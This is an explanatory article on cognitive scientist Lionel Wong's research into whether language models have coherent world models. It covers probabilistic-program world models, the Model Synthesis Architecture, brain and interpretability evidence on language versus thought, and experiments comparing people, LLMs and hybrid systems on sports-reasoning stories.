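# Lionel Wong on whether language models have coherent world models

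## Who Lionel Wong is and what Wong means by a world model

Lionel (Lio) Wong is a cognitive scientist who studies how people understand language and reason about what they learn from it. Wong completed a doctorate at MIT in 2024 under Joshua Tenenbaum and Jacob Andreas. The thesis, *From Words to Worlds*, won the Cognitive Science Society's Glushko dissertation prize in 2025. Wong's CV (2026) lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford until 2027, then an assistant professorship at Brown University. On a personal research page, Wong describes the central puzzle as how people do so much with so little. They learn a language from very little data, with a brain that uses less energy than a laptop, and still work out what matters for understanding someone at a given moment.

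In much of this work, nearly all of it joint, Wong and coauthors propose that a large language model (LLM) should translate sentences into code, and that separate software should do the reasoning inside an explicit world model. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Developers often train it further to follow instructions or to reason.

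Wong uses "world model" to mean a probabilistic model of a situation that specifies what can vary, how likely each possibility is, and what causes what. One can use such a model to infer hidden facts, predict events and plan. Other researchers use the phrase for any system that simulates possible futures, as *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) does, or for a representation of the world that forms inside a network during training.

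Wong writes world models as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is code that contains random choices, so each run generates one possible state of the world. Over many runs, likely states come up more often than unlikely ones. This format draws on an older hypothesis in cognitive science, the probabilistic language of thought, which holds that people think by composing and running something like these programs in their heads.

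### Rational meaning construction

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) set out a framework called rational meaning construction, in which understanding a sentence means translating it into an expression in a probabilistic program. They built a working version from two existing tools: Codex, an early code-writing LLM from OpenAI, which translated the sentences, and Church, a programming language for probabilistic models, which did the inference.

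Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament, a task that psychologists had already used to study how people judge hidden traits from a few results. The players are named after the authors (Lio is Wong). Before any particular match is described, a short program defines how tug-of-war works. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Each player also has a laziness between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the player slacks off in a given match and pulls at half strength. A team's pull is the sum of its members' pulls, and the team with the stronger pull wins.

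In Church, the rule for strength takes one line:

`(define strength (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 50 20))))`

The instruction `mem` stores a player's strength after the first draw, so Josh is exactly as strong in the fourth match of a simulated tournament as in the first. The program makes a new draw for each match to determine whether a player slacks off. It thus separates what is constant about a person from what changes from match to match, and every later inference preserves that separation.

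Then a friend describes the weekend's results. Josh beat Lio, then beat Alex, and then held off the two of them together. To translate these sentences, the researchers gave Codex a prompt with the whole tug-of-war program, a handful of sample translations and the new sentence at the end. Codex continued the pattern. A statement of fact becomes a "condition" expression, which restricts the possible worlds to those where the fact holds:

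`(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))`

A question becomes a "query" expression, which specifies what the listener wants to know, such as Josh's strength or the winner of a future match. Facts and questions can come in any order, as in conversation, and the system answers each query using all the conditions given so far. The user had to label each sentence as a fact or a question, though Wong and colleagues thought an LLM could probably do that too.

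The translation keeps only what the program can represent. "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" becomes a negated `won-against`, which loses the hint that the pair coordinated well because the program has no variable for teamwork. Vague words also have to become numbers. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. The authors concede that such thresholds are arbitrary and that there is no correct answer to compare them to. Choosing 0.9 already involves a small judgment about what the speaker probably meant, so translation and reasoning are less sharply separated than the architecture suggests.

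Church performs inference by rejection sampling, the simplest method available. It runs the tug-of-war program to generate a complete possible tournament, with a strength and a laziness for everyone. If the tournament violates a condition, for example because Lio beats Josh, Church discards it and generates another. The remaining tournaments are a fair sample of the worlds consistent with the friend's story, and Church answers a query by tallying over them.

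In the paper's example, Church collected 1,000 surviving worlds. On average, Josh's strength in them was a little less than one standard deviation above the mean, so somewhat under 70. The friend had also mentioned a newcomer, Gabe. The system estimated the chance that Gabe would beat Josh at 23.90%, or 239 of the 1,000 worlds. Another 1,000 worlds could easily give a figure a percentage point or two away. The estimate reflects Josh's three wins, the possibility that he might still have a lazy day, and Gabe's unknown strength, which could be anything the bell curve allows.

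### Coherence, worked by hand

In the story's fourth round, Gabe unexpectedly beats Josh. Gabe may be very strong, or Josh may have been slacking. When Wong and colleagues ran the program with conditions that made Josh often lazy, the estimate of Gabe's strength shifted down. It shifted up when the conditions made Josh rarely lazy.

A smaller version, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose everyone knows that Josh is strong (60). Gabe is equally likely to be strong (60) or weak (40), and he always pulls at full strength. When Josh is lazy, he pulls at half strength (30). A coin flip settles ties. Gabe wins the match. How likely is it that Gabe is strong?

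In the first case, Josh is lazy 10% of the time. If Gabe is strong, he is certain to win when Josh is lazy (probability 0.10). When Josh pulls fully (0.90), the two tie at 60 and Gabe wins the coin toss half the time, which adds 0.45. A strong Gabe's total probability of winning is therefore 0.55. A weak Gabe can win only when Josh is lazy, so his probability of winning is 0.10. Strong and weak were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that Gabe is strong, given the win, is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.10), or about 0.85.

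Rejection sampling reaches the same answer by counting. Gabe is strong in about 500 of 1,000 simulated matches and wins 275 of those. He is weak in the other 500 or so and wins 50. The engine discards the 675 matches that Gabe loses, either outright or on a coin toss after a draw. Gabe is strong in 275 of the remaining 325.

If Josh is instead lazy 90% of the time and nothing else changes, a strong Gabe wins with probability 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 and a weak Gabe with probability 0.90. After a win, the chance that Gabe is strong is 0.95/1.85, or about 0.51. We learn almost nothing about Gabe from the win, because nearly anyone can beat Josh when he hardly tries.

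The same small model also answers questions about Josh's effort in the match and about a rematch:

| Probability, before and after Gabe's win | Josh lazy 10% of the time | Josh lazy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gabe is strong | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Josh was lazy in that match | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Gabe would win a rematch | 0.33 → 0.48 | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Coherence is agreement among a reasoner's answers to related questions, as if all of them came from one model of the situation. In the table, changing one belief (how lazy Josh tends to be) changes the others by amounts that the other beliefs determine. To test for coherence, suppose a witness reports that Josh was lazy in that match. Gabe's win is then no evidence of his strength, and the probability that he is strong falls back to 0.50. If the witness reports instead that Josh pulled with full strength, a weak Gabe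 could not have won, so the probability rises to 1. The average of these two answers, weighted by the probability of each case (0.31 and 0.69), must equal the original 0.85, and it does. If someone put the probability that Gabe is strong at 0.85 and the probability that Josh was lazy at 0.31, but answered 0.70 for Gabe's being strong when told that Josh had pulled fully, those answers could not all come from one model of the match.

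A coherent model can still be wrong. If lazy players actually pull at a quarter of their strength, or if Gabe has lazy days too, the model's answers will be consistent with each other but inaccurate.

Another of the 2023 examples shows that the same kind of coherence applies outside sport. A friend says that Avery has a sister, Blake, that their father is Charlie, and that Charlie is Dana's grandfather. Dana's parent could be Avery, Blake, or possibly a third sibling nobody has mentioned. Learning that Blake has two children makes Blake more likely to be the parent, but then learning that Dana is an only child rules Blake out. A program that generates random family trees handles both the change in probability and the logical exclusion with the same condition-and-query method. Wong and colleagues added a simple physics simulator to the program for sentences about moving objects, and a planning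 algorithm for sentences about people choosing a restaurant, and left the rest of the scheme unchanged.

### Where the world model comes from

In all of these examples (tug-of-war, families, objects and restaurants), the researchers had already written the world model themselves, as a program. An LLM that translates "Josh beat Lio" into a condition on `won-against` is useful only if someone has first defined `won-against`.

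The 2023 paper partly removes that dependence. A third kind of expression, "define", adds new concepts to an existing model. The researchers added a Northern Paiute word for a father's sister to the family program by stating its meaning in English. They also had Codex build the tug-of-war model from scratch. Its prompt contained an unrelated model of coughs and diseases as an example, followed by a description of the game, one sentence at a time. The description said, for instance, that strength varies widely between people and that each person is lazy some percentage of the time. Codex recovered the structure of the handwritten program, though not necessarily its numbers. A sentence saying that strength varies does not specify whether the average is 50 or 100, and Wong and colleagues treat its meaning as a spread of possible definitions rather than a single one.

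But someone still had to state all of this background knowledge. People rarely explain to a listener that the stronger team wins, or that tired players pull less hard. Listeners fill that in themselves, and only the parts relevant to the conversation. Wong and colleagues called this an open problem and connected it to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI and philosophy about how a reasoner who knows a great deal finds the few pieces of knowledge that are relevant.

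Two years later, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) offered a solution, the Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They credit the underlying idea to earlier work by their coauthor Tyler Brooke-Wilson. On this view, a mind builds a small model for each situation and reasons inside it, rather than keeping one big model of the world ready for every question.

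The authors state the idea as an approximation. An ideal reasoner with a task (a description of a situation, some observations and some questions) would compute the probability of each answer A given the task and everything the reasoner knows. The MSA computes the probability of the answer given a small, purpose-built model:

P(A | ad-hoc model) ≈ P(A | task, all knowledge)

The approximation has two parts. The reasoner first swaps all knowledge for a relevant subset, and then turns that subset into a model.

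No real reasoner can compute the right-hand side. Exact probabilistic inference has no efficient method that works in general, because the number of possible worlds multiplies with every uncertain fact. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion combinations, and a person knows far more than thirty things. In *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, a follow-up on which Wong is a senior author, Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty for a doctor. An ideal diagnosis would require a causal model of the entire medical literature and of what doctors know but have never published, a way to connect that model to a patient's passing remark about shoveling snow, and inference over all of it. Most of that computation would also be unnecessary, since only a small part of what a reasoner knows matters on any one occasion.

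An example from the 2025 paper shows how the MSA works. In a tug-of-war tournament, Kay beats Avery in the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. Nobody has told the system how injuries work. It uses Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as its LLM and goes through five stages.

1. It parses the text. The LLM turns each observation and each question into code, much as Codex did. For Kay it writes a condition containing `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match({athlete: 'kay', match: 1})`. No such function exists at this point. The expression is a placeholder that the finished program will have to define.

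2. It retrieves background knowledge. The LLM writes out in plain English what the story leaves unsaid: muscle injuries are rare in any given match, an injury affects the matches after it, stronger athletes probably tend to try harder.

3. It sketches the dependencies. Together with the description, the LLM lists which quantities depend on which. Kay's effective pull in a match depends on Kay's underlying strength, on effort in that match, and on any earlier shoulder injury. The LLM produces eight drafts of description and list, scores them, and passes on the best. The authors included the list because they found that the final programs then matched the description more faithfully.

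4. It writes the program, in a probabilistic language named WebPPL. In Kay's case the program gives every athlete a 5% chance of this injury in any match and cuts an injured athlete's pull to 70%. The system keeps the first program that runs and returns answers.

5. It runs inference by rejection sampling, as in 2023, and answers all the questions about the tournament from that one program.

A hypothetical athlete with a strength of 60 and full effort would pull 60 before the injury and 42 after it. The model therefore predicts that Kay will do worse in later matches without lowering its estimate of Kay's underlying strength. If Kay does lose one, the loss lowers that estimate less than it would have without the injury. These results follow from where the injury appears in the program, and no one wrote a rule for them.

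The LLM's prompt helped it by including complete worked models for other sports. In stories like Kay's, the system often failed to make an injury affect later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for before and after. The checks are also weaker than they may sound, because Llama both wrote the drafts and scored them for relevance, and the final test was only whether the program ran. Nothing in the pipeline compares the 5% or the 70% with real injuries. The approximation sign is a hypothesis about good model-building, and a model that leaves out the decisive variable will be far off even though it is coherent.

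The MSA does offer a model that a person can read. Collins and colleagues used the same design to suggest diagnoses for an invented patient, Sean, who has chest pain. One of the resulting programs sets the prior weight of a heart attack at 0.0001 for a teenager and 0.01 for anyone else, and the weight of a collapsed lung at 0.01 for an athlete. It gives a collapsed lung a 90% chance of causing a clicking noise in the chest, against 20% for a sports injury. On those figures, and ignoring his other symptoms, a teenage athlete's probability of a collapsed lung rises from about 5% to about 30% when he mentions the clicking. A doctor who disagrees can find the number responsible and change it. Collins and colleagues noticed from the code that being an athlete did not lower Sean's risk of a heart attack, though one might expect it to.

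This design provides coherence only among the answers from a single program, and the next program may divide up the situation differently. In 2023 Wong and colleagues had already said it was unclear whether a succession of small models could count, even in principle, as an approximation to reasoning in one large model. The medical system shows the problem on a small scale. It wrote 20 programs for the version of Sean's case with the clicking chest, and ten of them ran. Four of those ten listed a collapsed lung among the possible causes, and the other six did not.

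## Why Wong and coauthors separate thinking from language

An LLM that can write a program about Sean's chest pain could also estimate the probability of a collapsed lung directly. In 2023, Wong and colleagues explained why they have it write a program instead. They argued that thinking is inference and planning over a structured model of the world, and that in people it comes before language. In their view, a network that learns to predict text may come to approximate such thinking, but nothing in its design makes it do so consistently. They concluded that developers should build AI around a system for thinking and use language models to translate into it.

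The opening step is close to a definition of thinking, and it also covers animals. Wong and colleagues cite experiments on bees, zebrafish, mice, birds and primates. People differ from other animals in the range of problems they take on, many of them invented and useless for survival. None of this shows that the models consist of code, and a bee's presumably do not. The evidence for probabilistic programs is instead that psychologists have used hand-written ones to predict people's judgments about physics, causes and other people's goals.

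Most of the evidence that thinking comes before language is about children. Before they can talk, infants have expectations about how objects move and what other people are trying to do. They then learn a language from a tiny amount of speech compared with what an LLM is trained on. Deaf children with no exposure to language have invented sign languages with the basic features of any other language, which suggests that they already had thoughts to express. Wong and colleagues describe the relationship between language and thought in people as "almost the inverse" of that in today's LLMs, which start with language and learn from it whatever thinking they do.

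Wong and colleagues trust an LLM with the translation because a mind can store the results of repetitive work and reuse them, which they call amortizing. Recognizing a cup in ordinary light is repetitive in this way. So is getting from a sentence to its meaning, because speakers use the same words and constructions in regular ways. Working out who will win a match under circumstances nobody has met before is much less repetitive. A system that learns patterns should therefore do well at translation but be less reliable at open-ended reasoning. Wong and colleagues do not treat the boundary as fixed, and they imagine later systems that learn to predict some of the engine's answers instead of computing them, with a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

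### What a program guarantees

The worry about prediction is older than LLMs. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked systematicity. Human thought is systematic in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system builds both thoughts from the same parts in a different order, whereas a network may learn to handle one sentence without the other.

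Wong and colleagues apply the point to LLMs, which "do not need to produce systematic results by construction". They expect unsystematic results mainly out of distribution, on inputs unlike a model's training examples.

But symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn that a machine can build its sentences from the parts "John", "Mary" and "loves" and still follow a program that never produces "Mary loves John". Similarly, the tug-of-war program can represent Lio beating Josh as easily as Josh beating Lio because its `won-against` function accepts any two teams. Its authors could have written a function that covered only Josh's victories. Every probabilistic program does provide the narrower guarantee that, apart from sampling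 error, the answers correct inference draws from it are coherent.

Researchers still disagree about how far networks have met the 1988 challenge. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small language-learning tasks and reported that it generalized much as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that this network struggled with rules even slightly out of distribution. The network is small and was built for the purpose, so its failures do not carry over directly to LLMs. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favorable to networks, arguing that the gap between them and people remains but is smaller than ever. It also says that people use shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal, which complicates any argument that holds networks to perfect systematicity as the human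 standard.

Wong and colleagues concede that current or future LLMs may in principle recover the representations and algorithms needed to reason over language, and may approximate them successfully in many settings. In their preliminary tests on examples like the tug-of-war, LLMs sometimes appeared to do so already. On more complicated variations, the outputs diverged from the researchers' intuitions, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people's answers would have been.

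They also suggest that any system that reasons well over language must carry out computations like theirs, explicitly or implicitly. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for a similar possibility, that a network might implement a symbol system much as hardware implements software. Finding such computations inside an LLM would confirm Wong's hypothesis about reasoning but weaken the practical case for a separate engine.

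In 2023, Wong and colleagues gave three reasons for separating thinking from language, without claiming that LLMs cannot reason. The first is that an explicit engine is consistent by design, and a person can read and edit the model it uses. The second is the design's likeness to people. The third is that they expected learning to translate sentences into programs would take much less text than learning to predict text in general. They did not test this, since their translator, Codex, was a version of GPT-3 with further training on code.

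The conclusion also sets them apart from developers who were then attaching calculators, search engines and planners to LLMs. Wong and colleagues call it "inverted" to treat a probabilistic engine as one more of these tools. In the design they want, reasoning happens in the probabilistic language of thought, and physics simulators, planners and the language model itself all plug into it. They add that even if LLMs improve greatly, engineers may still want to keep reasoning and language separate so that they can check each on its own.

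### Language and thought in the brain

Wong and colleagues base their claim that thought is distinct from language in the brain partly on *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023). Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the use of language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, social understanding and the ability to keep track of a situation.

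Confusing language with thinking leads to two fallacies. One is to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking, as people did even with Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The other is to assume that a system that is bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. These assumptions are logically equivalent, but enthusiasts tend to make the first and critics the second.

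The distinction comes from neuroscience. When people read, hear or produce sentences in a brain scanner, a connected set of brain areas, usually on the left side, becomes active. Researchers call these areas the language network. The network does not respond in this way when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone's state of mind.

Scans show which areas are active but not which are necessary, so evidence from brain damage matters too. Global aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, can destroy nearly all of a person's ability to speak and understand language. Some people with it can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. If those abilities depended on the language network, they should have been lost when it was damaged.

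Situation modeling is the functional skill closest to what Wong means by a world model. Readers do it when they follow a story, keeping track of who is there, how they are related and what has happened to them. The brain's language network does not seem to follow structure beyond a single clause. A different set of areas, the default network, appears to connect events over longer stretches, even in stories without words. Mahowald and colleagues found mixed evidence of situation modeling in LLMs. Some appeared to update an internal record of a changing situation, but LLMs also produced continuations such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

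Mahowald and colleagues think next-word prediction is enough to teach formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. It rewards a plausible continuation whether or not the statement is true, and ordinary text leaves out much common sense because people rarely say what everyone knows. But text also contains a vast amount of information about the world, so Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. Some of their examples, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, are out of date. Their distinction does not depend on these examples, because it concerns the kind of skill a task needs rather than how well any one LLM performs.

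They also report that one network, trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of English grammar on which people score 89%. This fits Wong's hope for a small translator, although choosing grammatical sentences is much easier than writing a correct program.

As a remedy, Mahowald and colleagues recommend modular systems, with separate parts for formal and functional competence. They say developers can either build the parts separately and connect them, or train a single network under conditions that encourage specialized parts to form. Their examples of the first approach include Wong's architecture, which they call promising. They also grant that a system without the brain's divisions could in theory behave the same way.

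Tenenbaum is an author of both papers, and each cites the other, so they are not independent sources. Mahowald and colleagues diagnose a problem and leave the solution open, whereas Wong and colleagues propose a specific architecture built around probabilistic programs. The brain evidence supports the diagnosis better than the architecture. It shows reasoning in several specialized networks outside the language network, but no sign that any of them runs probabilistic programs. Wong and colleagues can reply that their programs also call on specialized parts, such as a physics simulator, but that shows only that their design is compatible with the brain's.

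Researchers also disagree about what the human evidence means. Wong and colleagues cited deaf children without language input as evidence that thought comes before language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. Both observations can be true if children have thoughts to express before they have a language but need language to develop some kinds of thought further.

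Lupyan and colleagues also read aphasia differently. Some patients do worse on nonverbal reasoning tests, or fail to notice that cherries and bricks are alike in color. Social reasoning tends to survive, perhaps because language helps build that ability in childhood and is no longer needed to use it. On this view, separate networks in an adult brain may result from practice, and they reveal little about where an ability came from. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, make the same point about development, though they are far more doubtful about LLMs and dispute even their formal competence.

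This objection doesn't challenge the evidence from infants and animals, or from some adults who reason well after losing language. But it does weaken the inference from that evidence to human reasoning in general. The abstract reasoning that matters most for AI may depend on concepts that people get from language, which LLMs also learn from.

### Separation inside language models

Even without a modular design, LLMs might become modular through training. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for separate mechanisms for formal and functional tasks in five LLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters, all without instruction training. They used five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects, and five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box or completing "The war lasted from the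 year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

For each task, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task almost alone. For example, given "The keys on the cabinet", an LLM should continue with "are". They replaced the activity outside a candidate circuit with activity recorded from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the LLM still favored "are", the circuit contained most of what the task required. They kept the smallest circuit of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the original performance.

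The circuits for two formal tasks typically shared only 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional task. A unified language network like the brain's should have produced much more overlap among the formal tasks.

The researchers then tried using one task's circuit to perform another. On a scale where 1 is full performance and 0 is none, the typical score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one. Although all of these scores are low, the formal tasks ended up together when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could solve them. Hanna and colleagues concluded that a separation of mechanisms may be emerging, without a single region for language.

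*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer division in six larger LLMs, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. (Jacob Andreas also coauthored Wong's 2023 paper, and Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on the 2026 study, coauthored Mahowald's.) The study used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the most important 0.1% of neurons, the network's basic units. On average, tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons, while tasks from different areas shared 3.0%.

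Next they disrupted one task's neurons and measured how accuracy changed on the other tasks. It fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same area and by 2.5% for tasks in other areas. LLMs with disrupted language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. When the researchers disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the LLMs reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. GPT-2, an early LLM that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad split between language and everything else.

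The two groups studied different tasks and measured different parts of the networks, so the later result does not overturn the earlier one. But it shows that a brain-like division of labor can arise in systems where nobody built it in, which weakens any argument that AI needs separately built modules because the brain has separate networks. It does not weaken the argument about guarantees, because a network can devote a separate set of neurons to physical reasoning and still give incoherent answers about a tug-of-war match.

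### Translator, tool or substrate

The guarantees don't cover the translation from language into code. If an LLM translates "Josh beat Lio" into a condition that Lio beat Josh, the engine will coherently infer that Lio is strong, and every later answer will be consistent with that mistake. Because the translator is an LLM, Wong's own reasoning implies that nothing guarantees it will treat similar sentences alike. Wong and colleagues suggest that a fuller system could score translations and reject bad ones. The mistake is also in a line of code, where someone who looks and knows what the sentence meant can find it.

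The problem grows when the LLM writes the whole world model, as in the Model Synthesis Architecture. Deciding that a pulled shoulder matters in later matches is hardly translation, and many people would call it the most intelligent part of the job. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay that gives the program's current position, Tenenbaum (2026) accepts a larger role for language. The 2023 paper used LLMs mainly to model how people turn other people's words into thoughts. Tenenbaum writes that in the newer architecture, LLMs also stand in for a person's own memory, finding relevant knowledge and useful analogies, and he calls language "a medium of thought". The final inference is still separate from language, but the thinking that leads up to it is much less so.

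Tenenbaum doubts scaling, the strategy of training ever larger models on more data, more strongly than he and his coauthors did in their 2023 paper. He contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up", in which a system starts, like an animal, with the ability to model the world and adds language later. He calls the industry's approach a bet worth making for anyone with a trillion dollars, but doubts that it is the best route to understanding the brain or building human-like machines. He cites GPT-5.2, among other examples, which in December 2025 had a perfect score on a hard American high-school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. This unevenness is puzzling, but it does not show that a different architecture would remove it.

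He also points to mice, which handle the physical world well with small brains and without huge amounts of training data. That comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the mouse's brain over a very long time. An engineer who wants a machine to start with the same advantage has to supply that structure somehow. Tenenbaum acknowledges that scientists wrote at least part of the code in each area where these models predict human reasoning closely. He also considers it an open question whether, and in what sense, the Model Synthesis Architecture resembles the brain.

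Coding agents, which are LLMs that write programs, run them and act on the results, have made it harder to distinguish a tool from a substrate. An agent that writes a tug-of-war model, runs it and reports the result has done the same calculation as Wong's system, but the language model controls the process. Tenenbaum welcomes these agents, and expects that probabilistic models that once took weeks to program will soon take a day or less. But he calls it "backward" to treat language as the source of thinking and everything else as its tool.

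The remaining difference is that Wong's design requires the answer to come from the program and new evidence to go into it. A coding agent can decide that a question does not need a model, or run one and ignore the output. The agent keeps the program's guarantee only when it uses the program's answer. Its freedom is also useful, because it can rewrite the model when a result looks absurd, whereas the 2025 prototype kept the first program that ran.

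## Experiments comparing people, language models and hybrid systems

Wong and coauthors first compared people, an LLM and a hybrid system in 2022, a year before they published rational meaning construction. In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to write plans for achieving goals or explanations of unexpected events. The prompts included 28 goals, ranging from washing the dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof, and 28 events. One group answered freely. For each prompt, a second group had to avoid the noun the first group had used most, and a third had to avoid every noun in the first group's answers. The researchers added these restrictions to force people to think of something new.

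GPT-3, then a leading LLM, answered the same prompts after seeing 12 or 15 examples. Another 393 people rated the answers without knowing which came from GPT-3. Human answers scored higher than GPT-3's in every condition, and their scores fell less as the restrictions tightened. Some of GPT-3's explanations showed little grasp of the physical world. In one, blue dye did not show up on a carpet because the carpet was white.

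Collins and colleagues then tried a hybrid system on a simpler task, stacking household objects on a table in a required arrangement. Codex translated each request into a formal planning language, and a search algorithm worked out the moves. A different LLM, GPT-Neo, wrote its moves directly. The hybrid did better at every level of difficulty, and GPT-Neo solved none of the hardest problems. But because the two systems used different LLMs, the search algorithm may not account for the whole gap. The two success rates also fell by similar amounts as problems got harder, so the hybrid was not clearly less affected by difficulty. This may be because GPT-Neo's success rate could not fall below zero, or because Codex had trouble translating unfamiliar requests.

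### The Model Olympics

In the 2025 study, Wong and colleagues compared the Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) with Llama-3.1-70B working alone. The MSA also uses Llama-3.1-70B, so both systems had the same LLM. The researchers tested them on a set of sports stories called the Model Olympics.

The stories cover three sports. Tug-of-war problems are widely published, so they may be in an LLM's training data. The canoe-racing problems have almost the same structure, in which each athlete has a fixed strength and an effort that varies from race to race. The researchers devised them for the study, so they could not have been in Llama's training data. In the biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, shooting accuracy replaces effort.

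In one tug-of-war story, Peyton and Avery lose to Blake and Casey. The four then change partners twice, and Peyton's side loses both times. Each of the others has lost only when paired with Peyton, so Peyton is probably the weak one. Three of the eight questions that follow are about where Peyton, Avery and Blake would rank in strength among 100 random athletes, and three are about how much effort each of them put into the second match. The last two are about who would win new matches, and by how much, when a newcomer called Gale joins in.

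The questions are linked because a reader who blames Peyton's losses on low effort has less reason to rank Peyton as weak. Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a slider. They could put all the clicks in one place if they were sure, or spread them out if they were not.

In the first experiment, 78 people read a full description of how strength and effort (or accuracy) produce a result. In the second, 80 people judged the same patterns of wins and losses, but the background only named the relevant qualities, so readers had to work out how they combined.

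The third experiment used facts that the researchers had not planned for. They asked participants to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their prediction, such as that Ness has just had an energy drink or Kay has barely slept. Twenty other people then judged nine stories containing such details. A program written in advance for tug-of-war has no variable for energy drinks. The MSA added that variable, and in one program the drink raised an athlete's pull by 30%.

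For each story, the MSA simulated ten participants, each with a newly written program. Llama on its own answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). Like the human participants, it gave five answers to each question. The first two experiments also included a hand-written program for each sport.

### How closely the systems matched people

Wong and colleagues used two measures of fit. The first, R², is the square of the correlation between people's and a system's average answers across the questions. It is 0 when the two sets of averages have no linear relationship and 1 when they fall exactly on a line if plotted against each other. R² can be high despite large errors. If people rate three athletes at 30, 50 and 70, and a system rates them at 50, 60 and 70, R² is 1 even though the system overrates the weakest athlete by 20 points.

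The second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares the whole spread of answers, and a lower distance means a closer match. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because you can picture the answers as piles of earth along the slider. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, counting how much earth moves and how far. Suppose half of people's clicks are at 20 and half at 80, while all of a system's are at 50. Both averages are 50, but the distance is 30 because every click would have to move 30 points.

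People disagree with each other, which limits how well any system can match them. To estimate that limit, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves. By the Wasserstein measure, the MSA's answers were about as close to people's as the two halves were to each other. The MSA also explained people's judgments about as well as the hand-written programs did.

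Llama alone generally matched people less well than the MSA did, even with chain of thought. In many cases, its answers with and without chain of thought resembled each other more than either set resembled people's. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall R² with people of 0.769 for the MSA on sports stories and 0.509 for an LLM answering alone, but that LLM was a smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

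The MSA's advantage varied by sport. It was larger in canoe racing than in tug-of-war, as expected if LLMs reason less reliably out of distribution. But in the biathlon, which the researchers had chosen to be the least familiar sport, Llama alone did about as well as the MSA. They suggest that participants knew little about biathlon, while Llama knew a lot about it whether or not it was writing a program. This explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the result. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, which left out the biathlon.

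Surprising results seem to have caused some of Llama's trouble. In one canoe story, teams with athlete A usually beat teams with athlete C, losing only once. People judged C to be weaker than average. Llama, with or without chain of thought, rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would beat A's next time.

A simplified calculation, not from the paper, shows why one loss should matter less than that. Suppose A and C race alone, each is equally likely to be the stronger, and the stronger one wins 80% of the time. Each win by A multiplies the odds that A is stronger by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each loss divides them by 4. Four wins bring the odds to 256 to 1, and one loss then lowers them to 64 to 1. A program that includes both strength and race-to-race variation weighs the results this way automatically.

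Wong and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be better at retrieving relevant knowledge than at integrating it into one coherent picture. The design gives this some support, because the same Llama model supplied the MSA's background knowledge, and the two systems differed mainly in how that knowledge was then used. But when Llama answered alone, its prompt contained the story and the instructions written for human participants, without the worked models in the MSA's prompt. Some of the MSA's advantage may have come from those examples.

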